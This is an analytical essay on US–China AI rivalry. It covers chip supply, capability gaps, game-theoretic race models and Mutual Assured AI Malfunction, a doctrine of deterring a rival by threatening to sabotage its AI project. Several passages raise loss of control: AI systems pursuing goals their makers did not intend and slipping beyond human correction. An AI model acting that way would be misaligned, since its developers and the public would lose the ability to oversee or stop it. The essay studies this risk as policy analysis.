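# Can US–China rivalry stabilise frontier AI development? Deterrence, restraint and the chip supply chain as leverage

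## Frontier AI, computing power and what stability would mean

The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, work on open problems in mathematics and search a computer network for security holes, and governments now treat such models as a source of economic and military power. Both countries depend on a supply chain for AI chips that the other can partly disrupt. Some strategists think this mutual vulnerability could slow or prevent a reckless race toward much stronger AI, while others think it makes secrecy, racing and war more likely.

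That disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much hardware a leading model needs and how far apart the two countries are in AI, and partly about the word "stabilise", which can mean at least three things.

### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the commentator scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* To train a model, developers run huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly make small adjustments to the numbers to improve its outputs. Training and running a model both consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). They call the computing power this takes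 "compute".

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter in use for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Training a model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶, floating-point operations (FLOP). An AI chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need roughly 9,500 years to do this, while 100,000 of them working together would need about five weeks.

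The chips in a training run constantly exchange results over very fast links, so developers put them together in data centres with the cooling and electricity they need. A hundred thousand chips is a realistic number for one machine. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the US Department of Energy plans a system of that size, Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory. It will use GPUs, the specialised processors that most AI developers use.

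Developers keep buying more of these chips because adding compute has kept improving their AI systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that, for at least a decade, the dominant approach to AI has turned ever more data and computing power into steadily better performance.

Compute also matters after training, because a model needs it to produce every answer. A company with twice the chips can run about twice as many copies of the same model. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore expect national power to depend on both how capable a country's AI is and how many chips it has to run it. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.) They compare chips to uranium in the nuclear age,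 when states that secured uranium could negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons. The comparison is persuasive largely because very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

### Where the two countries stand

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly released models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the American frontier. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the models.

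Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI vary by source. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Moonshot later published its Kimi K3 model's scores on 35 benchmarks (standard tests). By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which results to publish, so they probably overstate K3's performance somewhat, yet K3 still lost to Fable 5 on most of the tests. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

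Eight months and 3 percent could describe the same gap. If the best score on some test rises from 90 to 93 over eight months, a model eight months behind trails by about 3 percent. Percentage gaps also shrink as models approach the top mark on a test, whatever the real distance between them. The research group Epoch AI relies less on any single test by combining many into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

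CAISI compared publicly released models, so its estimate excludes models that developers in either country use only internally. The true gap is wider than eight months if American companies hold back stronger systems for longer than Chinese companies do, and narrower if Chinese companies hold theirs back for longer.

It is clearer that China is catching up than how far behind it remains. The German broadcaster DW reported in summer 2026 that China had gone from as much as five years behind to just a few months, and that American curbs on high-end chips had led Chinese firms to focus on open models that run on "good enough" technology. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it also found a growing number of Chinese companies working at the domestic frontier. A bargain would therefore have to bind several Chinese developers, as well as several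 American ones.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US and Chinese governments will agree on the size of the gap between them, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are often imprecise. They worry that the two governments could look at the same evidence, reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and go into a conflict each believing that it would probably win.

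### Superintelligence and loss of control

Worry about superintelligence makes a lead of some months in AI seem worth fighting over, which it might not be if AI improved at an even pace. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it. In the usual account of how it might be built, AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, which then build better ones again. Hendrycks and colleagues call this process an intelligence recursion once it is fully autonomous. A country that started one a few months early might get far ahead before its rival could respond.

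On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecast dates for advanced AI sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They set the threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

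Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate (it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

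That surprise is a reason to think that progress is faster than careful people expected, but also a reason not to rely too heavily on the same group's next dates. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Older forecasts were much later. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but such estimates have shortened quickly since.

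For the question of stability the exact year matters less than whether leaders in Washington and Beijing come to believe that it is close.

A second fear, loss of control, has no real counterpart in the nuclear age. It means an AI system acting against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Unlike a bomb, which can go off by accident but has no goals, an AI system far more capable than its makers might pursue goals of its own. Rendall and colleagues list loss of control as the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have. Those races already carried the other dangers, which are that a rival overtakes you or that the race sets off a war.

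Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival's AI project looks threatening whether it goes well or badly. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it might gain the means to dominate everyone else. The argument depends on AI powerful enough to cause either outcome, so people who doubt that such AI is near have less reason to accept it.

### "Super Intelligence" in official American usage

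An executive order of 29 September 2026 added another source of confusion to the vocabulary. In *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order takes its definition from an existing statute on artificial intelligence. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set, which would include a spam filter.

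The US government calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as two capitalised words, while "superintelligence", as one word, is the hypothetical kind of AI that researchers worry about. The official usage may still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, while Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. Agencies have also been inconsistent. Giella found a State Department web page that introduces an effort on Super Intelligence and then goes back to writing "AI".

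The wording matters because much depends on how each country reads the other's intentions. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." In the researchers' sense of the term, that is an open bid to build machines far beyond human ability, which some strategists think a rival should answer with sabotage. But the initiatives on the page include faster permits for data centres and a competition for schoolchildren. Chinese officials presumably know that the government and researchers use the term differently, since the White House says Xi Jinping agreed to the new term during a state visit that month (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Still, an official statement about "Super Intelligence" is now poor evidence, taken alone, of what a government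 is trying to build.

### Three things "stabilise" can mean

Strategic stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to attack first or to race for an advantage. Either incentive can change without the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

A government has an incentive to strike first when it thinks waiting will leave it worse off, and AI could create that belief in a new way. Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could find a country's missile submarines or make its enemy's missile defence nearly perfect, so that the country's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it. Others are sceptical, including the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could work even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report both views and add that the fear could do damage even if it were unfounded, because it could make leaders quicker to attack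 in a crisis.

An incentive to race is a reason to build faster than one otherwise would. It can be strong even when neither side is considering an attack. Each side speeds up because it expects the other to, and may cut safety testing to save time.

People also use "stabilise" to mean spending more time and care on safety, which is different from strategic stability. Two countries could reach a stable balance in which neither considers war, and each could still build an AI system that it could not control.

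A measure that helps with one of these can make another worse. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and agree among themselves to halt frontier training for six months, which gives them that time for safety work. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they will be only two months behind when the halt ends. They will then have more reason to race, because winning now looks possible, and the American companies will have less room to be careful. The effect on the incentive to attack is harder to predict. A Chinese leader who feared falling permanently behind might relax, while an American leader who saw the gap closing might start to consider sabotage.

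The subtraction in that example is too simple, because a halt in America also slows China to the extent that Chinese progress comes from American models. Writing on 1 December 2026, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split China's capabilities into those it develops at home and those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). They think the useful question is what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. If most of the catching-up is homegrown, a halt gains time for safety by giving up the lead. If much of it is derived, and American companies can make distillation harder, the trade-off is considerably better.

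Most proposals for stabilising the rivalry rely on threats, reassurance, control of supply or verified limits, though some combine them. Under the threat-based approach, each state stands ready to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, so that neither dares to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under reassurance, governments hold back where they can and talk through channels like the one for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026, so that neither acts on its worst guess about the other. To control supply, a state withholds or guarantees chips, or the machines and minerals used to make them, in order to change what its rival can do or has reason to do. Under verified limits, both sides accept a cap on AI training and let each other check compliance, largely by tracking the chips.

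## Whether the two countries are racing, and when either would hold back

All four kinds of proposal are meant to influence each government's decision whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. A small game shows what that decision depends on.

### The race as a two-player game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the payoffs for each outcome, with the American payoff first.

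| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one country races and the other holds back, the first gains a lead and scores 4, while the second scores 0. If both race, both make the effort but neither gets ahead, so each scores 1.

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does. China's scores follow the same pattern, so both race and score 1, although each would score 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people usually have it in mind when they say that America cannot slow down because China would not. Promises to hold back would not help, because each side would do better by breaking its promise.

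The payoffs so far leave out the risk of losing control of the AI. If racing, by one country or both, carries a probability r of that happening, and both countries then score −6 instead of their usual payoffs, a country that races while its rival holds back can expect 4(1 − r) − 6r, or 4 − 10r. When r is above 0.1, this is less than the 3 that each gets from mutual restraint, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too.

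A country that expects its rival to race should still race, because the danger exists whether or not it joins in. Racing is worth 1 − 7r and holding back is worth −6r, so racing is better by 1 − r. Each side now wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a small animal alone.

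The next thing to work out is how much trust restraint requires. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Compared with racing, restraint gains 10r − 1 if the rival also holds back and loses 1 − r if the rival races. It pays on average when q(10r − 1) > (1 − q)(1 − r), which simplifies to:

q > (1 − r) / (9r)

The threshold is 63% at r = 0.15, 44% at r = 0.2 and 26% at r = 0.3, so a country needs less confidence in its rival's restraint when the shared danger is greater.

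These numbers are illustrative, and the 10% cut-off depends only on a ratio. Racing alone gains 1 point over mutual restraint, and losing control means losing 9. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar game and also gets 10% when doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The cut-off falls to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk from AI at 10% or more. Both are still building AI, which fits a trust game in which neither expects the others to stop.

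The same post points out that the cut-off doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. The trust required, however, depends heavily on it. If being beaten scored −3 rather than 0, the trust required at r = 0.2 would rise from 44% to 76%. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

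### What the game leaves out

Restraint by either country depends on the choices of several companies. Suppose Chinese restraint requires five companies to hold back, and each does so with an independent probability of 85%. The probability that all five hold back is then 44%, which is right at the threshold for r = 0.2. Washington would have the same difficulty guaranteeing that American companies would hold back.

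Other countries are missing too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Most probably could not afford a frontier training run today, but as the cost falls, the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone.

The game also assumes that both governments know r and agree on it. If Washington puts it at 0.2 and Beijing at 0.05, Beijing will race whatever it expects Washington to do. If Washington knows or strongly suspects this, it will race too. Either government may also keep test results secret. Even if both governments estimate the danger correctly, each will therefore hold back only if it also believes that the other shares its estimate.

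In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, find the same two possible games with a more general model. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk reduction. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust game when it is less than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the threshold is c = 2.4.

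Their second version runs over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. If the baseline pace earns more than racing in the meantime and AGI looks distant, those returns can keep both sides from racing. If leaders expect AGI soon, the prize for reaching it counts for more, and cooperation gets harder if they think that prize outweighs the shared risk. The recent shortening of forecasts therefore makes restraint harder, unless leaders' fear of the technology also grows.

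In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play to the model makes the competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend).

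Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a race risks a war between great powers as well as a loss of control over the AI. They call this a "trust dilemma" and conclude that cooperation is achievable. That conclusion depends on both governments accepting the whole argument, because a leader who believes in the decisive advantage but not in the danger still has reason to race.

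The rivalry could also be a stag hunt for reasons other than the risk of catastrophe. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) point out that one country's use of an AI model does not use it up. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, for instance. They think both countries would gain more from trade and from jointly preventing mistakes than from working alone. This is convincing for commercial AI, but much less so for a superintelligence that let its owner dominate everyone else, because only one side could have that dominance.

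### How information and extra racers change the danger

The games so far treat racing as a yes-or-no choice, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

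When μ is 2, skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, having more teams increases the danger, and so does giving them more information. When teams know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a rival close behind therefore drops nearly all its precautions. Halving enmity lowers the two-team figures from 33% and 42% to 19% and 23%.

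Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and recklessness gives a team a large advantage, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's strength than for each to know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own strength and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams are then reckless, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The formula for the leader gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that America should race partly for safety, because it could then use some of a healthy lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume that China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use the lead this way. Armstrong and colleagues' model also makes the second assumption, since every team in it fears a disaster. A government that did not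 take the danger seriously could have a long lead and use none of it for safety.

The finding about information does not clearly count against having the two countries inspect each other, because the teams in this model learn how strong their rivals are, while an inspector would mainly check whether a rival was keeping to a limit. Knowing whether a rival is complying is what raises q in the trust game, and Abraham and colleagues think cooperation will not last without that knowledge. In practice one inspection might reveal both compliance and strength, but Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of building trust.

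### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese official documents give no clear sign that China is trying to build superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, without specifying a kind of AI. The most direct evidence of interest in AGI is a line in the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* translates as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That line commits the government to very little, and the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than superhuman ability.

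Other documents put applications first. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, and its most urgent concerns are economic growth and the country's demographic problems. In the People's Daily, the state planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

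Beijing's behaviour broadly matches its documents. Transformer finds no concerted effort to pool China's compute, as a serious state-led AGI project would need to do. Rendall and colleagues write that neither country has yet imposed the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo writes that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. This is a sweeping claim that outsiders would struggle to check.

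Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Transformer argues, however, that the Chinese companies' funding does not match their stated ambitions. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba is much larger.

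Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that the American approach will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world.

Whether more chips would change China's focus on applications depends on the reason for that focus. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on ever-larger training runs would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have less capital and fewer advanced chips than their American competitors. If scarcity is the main reason, China's priorities could change once it had more chips. If officials really see AI as something like electricity, more chips would mostly mean more applications.

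The documents are decent evidence that superintelligence is not the central aim of Chinese policy. They are much weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if it believed an American company was about to build it, and a secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan.

### Whose race it is

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence, but U.S. companies are* that the real contest is between American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

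There is good evidence that Americans have promoted the story of a race. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. By 2024 a congressional commission on China was recommending an American "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also records Altman and Amodei arguing that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states.

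The claim that the two countries are racing could still be true even though Americans make it loudly. Support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is also narrower than the number of publications suggests, because much of Transformer's article draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same research.

People in Washington also mean different things by a race. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a strategy that treats the first country to reach AGI as the permanent winner. President Trump has put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, as the administration's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25%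 fee. That decision makes sense if the countries are competing for market share, but very little sense if the first to reach AGI wins permanently.

If the race is mainly between American companies, Washington could slow them down by law without waiting for China, an option missing from the two-player game. The United States would lose part of its lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, competition from the nearest competitor reduces safety, and an American company's nearest competitor may well be another American company.

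People who think China matters more than this argue that capabilities and investment count for more than stated aims, because a government can change its aims in a week but takes years to build laboratories and data centres. Security planners therefore prepare for what a rival could do, which often alarms the rival and produces a security dilemma. Their argument is strong on capabilities. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes China as an "aggressive fast follower" whose developers trail by months at a fraction of the cost. A January 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese developers will be well placed to follow closely if Americans reach superintelligence.

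China, however, is not spending as if it planned to win a race. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and have a large lead in compute. A follower can stay close for less money because it learns from the leader, but overtaking is much harder. China therefore looks able to join a race late. Estimates of its strength deserve some caution. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past, and a false belief that the race is close could push leaders into taking catastrophic risks.

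Citing how closely China follows the US, AI Frontiers and the Lowy Institute argue that there may be no lasting dominance to win if the follower is always a few months behind. In the game, racing alone would then be worth less than 4. If it were worth 2.5, for example, restraint would be the better reply to restraint even when r is zero. The "dominance doctrine", as Amadori and colleagues call it, implies the opposite. Its supporters expect an intelligence recursion to make even a small lead permanent, which would raise the payoff from racing alone far above 4. Which game the two countries are in probably depends more on which of these views of AI development is right than on anything in China's planning documents.

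### Whether race talk weakens safety rules

Talk of a race could help to create one. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to compete if the idea of a race takes hold, and Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, thinks the talk is already having this effect. In the trust game, each American declaration of a race lowers Beijing's estimate of q. The publication Transformer reports one small piece of direct evidence. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

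The effect on American rules has drawn more attention. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a country must give up safety oversight in order to win. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and then tries to show that the sacrifice does not buy any. In Abiri's account it rests on three promises:

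- Deregulation will produce a lasting lead. Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation down. Abiri answers that well-designed rules reduce uncertainty and often help.
- The country will be safer overall. Abiri expects more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

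The first answer is weaker than it looks, because percentage gaps are a poor measure of a lead. It also fails if an intelligence recursion makes a lead of a few months grow by itself, although the warning about uncontrollable AI matters most in that situation. Much of the research that Abiri cites on innovation concerns environmental regulation, and one review of it found generally small effects on competitiveness. That supports the claim that safety rules need not hurt competitiveness much more than it supports the claim that they speed companies up. Frontier AI may also differ from car manufacturing.

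Lobbyists have used the race with China to argue against AI regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site carried the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but opponents had also raised other objections, so the veto does not prove that the warning worked. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A lobbyist quoted in Lawfare said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down in its race with China. The House passed the moratorium, but it never became law.

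Another case suggests that the race can be used to justify a decision after it has been made. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right. Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has cited competition with China in arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

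Race talk therefore gives officials a respectable reason to deregulate but doesn't guarantee that they will. It probably matters most when officials are undecided, and Rendall and colleagues show that the Trump administration was still warning in September 2026 that regulation could cost America ground to its competitors. If such warnings succeed, they could weaken restraint in a way the game makes easy to miss. Weaker safety rules raise r, which should make both governments more willing to hold back, but only if leaders can see the danger, and safety tests are one of the main ways they could learn of it.

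## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In the trust game, a country holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025, is meant to produce restraint without that confidence by making each side expect sabotage if it races. Critics soon objected that the threat is too weak to stop a determined government and that carrying it out could start a war.

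### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the fear that a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not the rival kept control of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the danger doesn't depend on any particular weapon. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.) A country with sole access to superhuman scientists could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Nobody could then hold it to an earlier promise to use its AI peacefully.

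Large AI projects are also easy to damage. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, and their size and heat output make them hard to build underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax and think a powerful state could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would use time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive.

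A government that fears its rival's project and can disable it will therefore do so. If the rival expects this sabotage, it will not bid for dominance.

The last step depends on what leaders believe as well as on what their militaries can do. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM works only if the main players already believe in it. A government that hasn't understood the threat will carry on with its project until the sabotage starts.

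### The escalation ladder and the stabilising measures

The possible responses form a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and, at the top, wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives two reasons for climbing it slowly: the rival gets a chance to back down after each step, and the attacker finds out whether milder measures are enough. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an AI safety organisation.)

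Hendrycks and Khoja believe that frightened states would sabotage each other with or without a doctrine, and they present MAIM as a way to make this less chaotic. They recommend that governments:

- describe in advance how they would escalate, and tie this to concrete national interests;
- keep talking about which AI projects they would find intolerable, starting with an intelligence recursion;
- avoid protecting their own projects in ways that a rival could take for a serious escalation;
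- accept inspections and other checks, so that nobody has to rely only on spies.

The arrangement is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will last for some years, until states can move to one they can verify more reliably.

MIRI considers the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to get rivals to accept inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state would need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI calls that blackmail and expects states to resist it.

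The advice about protection is awkward too, because *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping powerful AI away from terrorists. A company's security would have to stop terrorists but not foreign intelligence services. There is some gap between the security needed to stop each. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level security scale on which only the top level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.

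Better security against criminals still makes sabotage by a foreign state harder, and AI systems that find and fix bugs will probably also help defenders. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, the only threat left is a physical attack, and *Against racing to AGI* calls that a dangerously unstable situation. Its example is a government that mistakenly believes a particular data centre is training the most advanced AI so far and considers firing missiles at it.

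### How strong the threat has to be

Suppose success is worth V more to a government than holding back. Sabotage stops the project with probability q, and leaves the government D worse off than if it had held back. The government then does better by proceeding when

(1 − q)V > qD

It holds back when q is greater than V / (V + D).

| Extra cost of sabotage | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
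| D = 0 | No chance below 100% is enough |
| D = V/4 | Above 80% |
| D = V | Above 50% |
| D = 3V | Above 25% |
| D = 9V | Above 10% |

The top row represents the objection that RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised within days of the MAIM proposal. A country loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival sabotages it. If the two losses are about equal, D is roughly zero and the country might as well try. David Abecassis, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja discuss alongside RAND's, also thinks the penalty is too small to deter a dedicated rival.

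D is probably somewhat above zero, because a country that holds back keeps its data centres and can use them for ordinary business. But superintelligence is supposed to be worth far more. If it is worth 100 and the lost data centres are worth 5, the threat deters only if sabotage is more than 95% likely. MAIM starts from the premise that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, and the more complete that dominance is, the larger V becomes and the more likely sabotage has to be.

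*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies nearly the same condition to nuclear war, but adds a fixed loss from acting. In this version, D is the destruction of one's own country. If a first strike has a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth at least nine times that destruction to justify the attempt. The paper concludes that deterrence fails in a race to AGI because the winner controls everything and has no retaliation to fear. MAIM is meant to avoid this problem through sabotage before anyone wins, but the penalty is then much smaller than a nuclear war unless the sabotage escalates.

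Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection about cost. They say that threats can be useful even if the rival continues, because the rival has to divert resources from research to protection and reveals its intentions when it ignores warnings. They also suggest aiming the threat at especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, which would encourage the rival to choose safer ones.

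The suggestion about risky methods is the better answer, and the case for it is stronger than presented. RAND's objection assumes that obeying the threat means giving up the whole AI programme. If it means giving up only a recursion, the country can keep developing AI more slowly. Suppose slower development is worth 60, a successful recursion is still worth 100, and sabotage still means a loss of 5. Compared with slower development, defying the threat would gain 40 if the recursion succeeded and lose 65 if it were sabotaged, so the chance of sabotage needed to deter falls from 95% to 38%.

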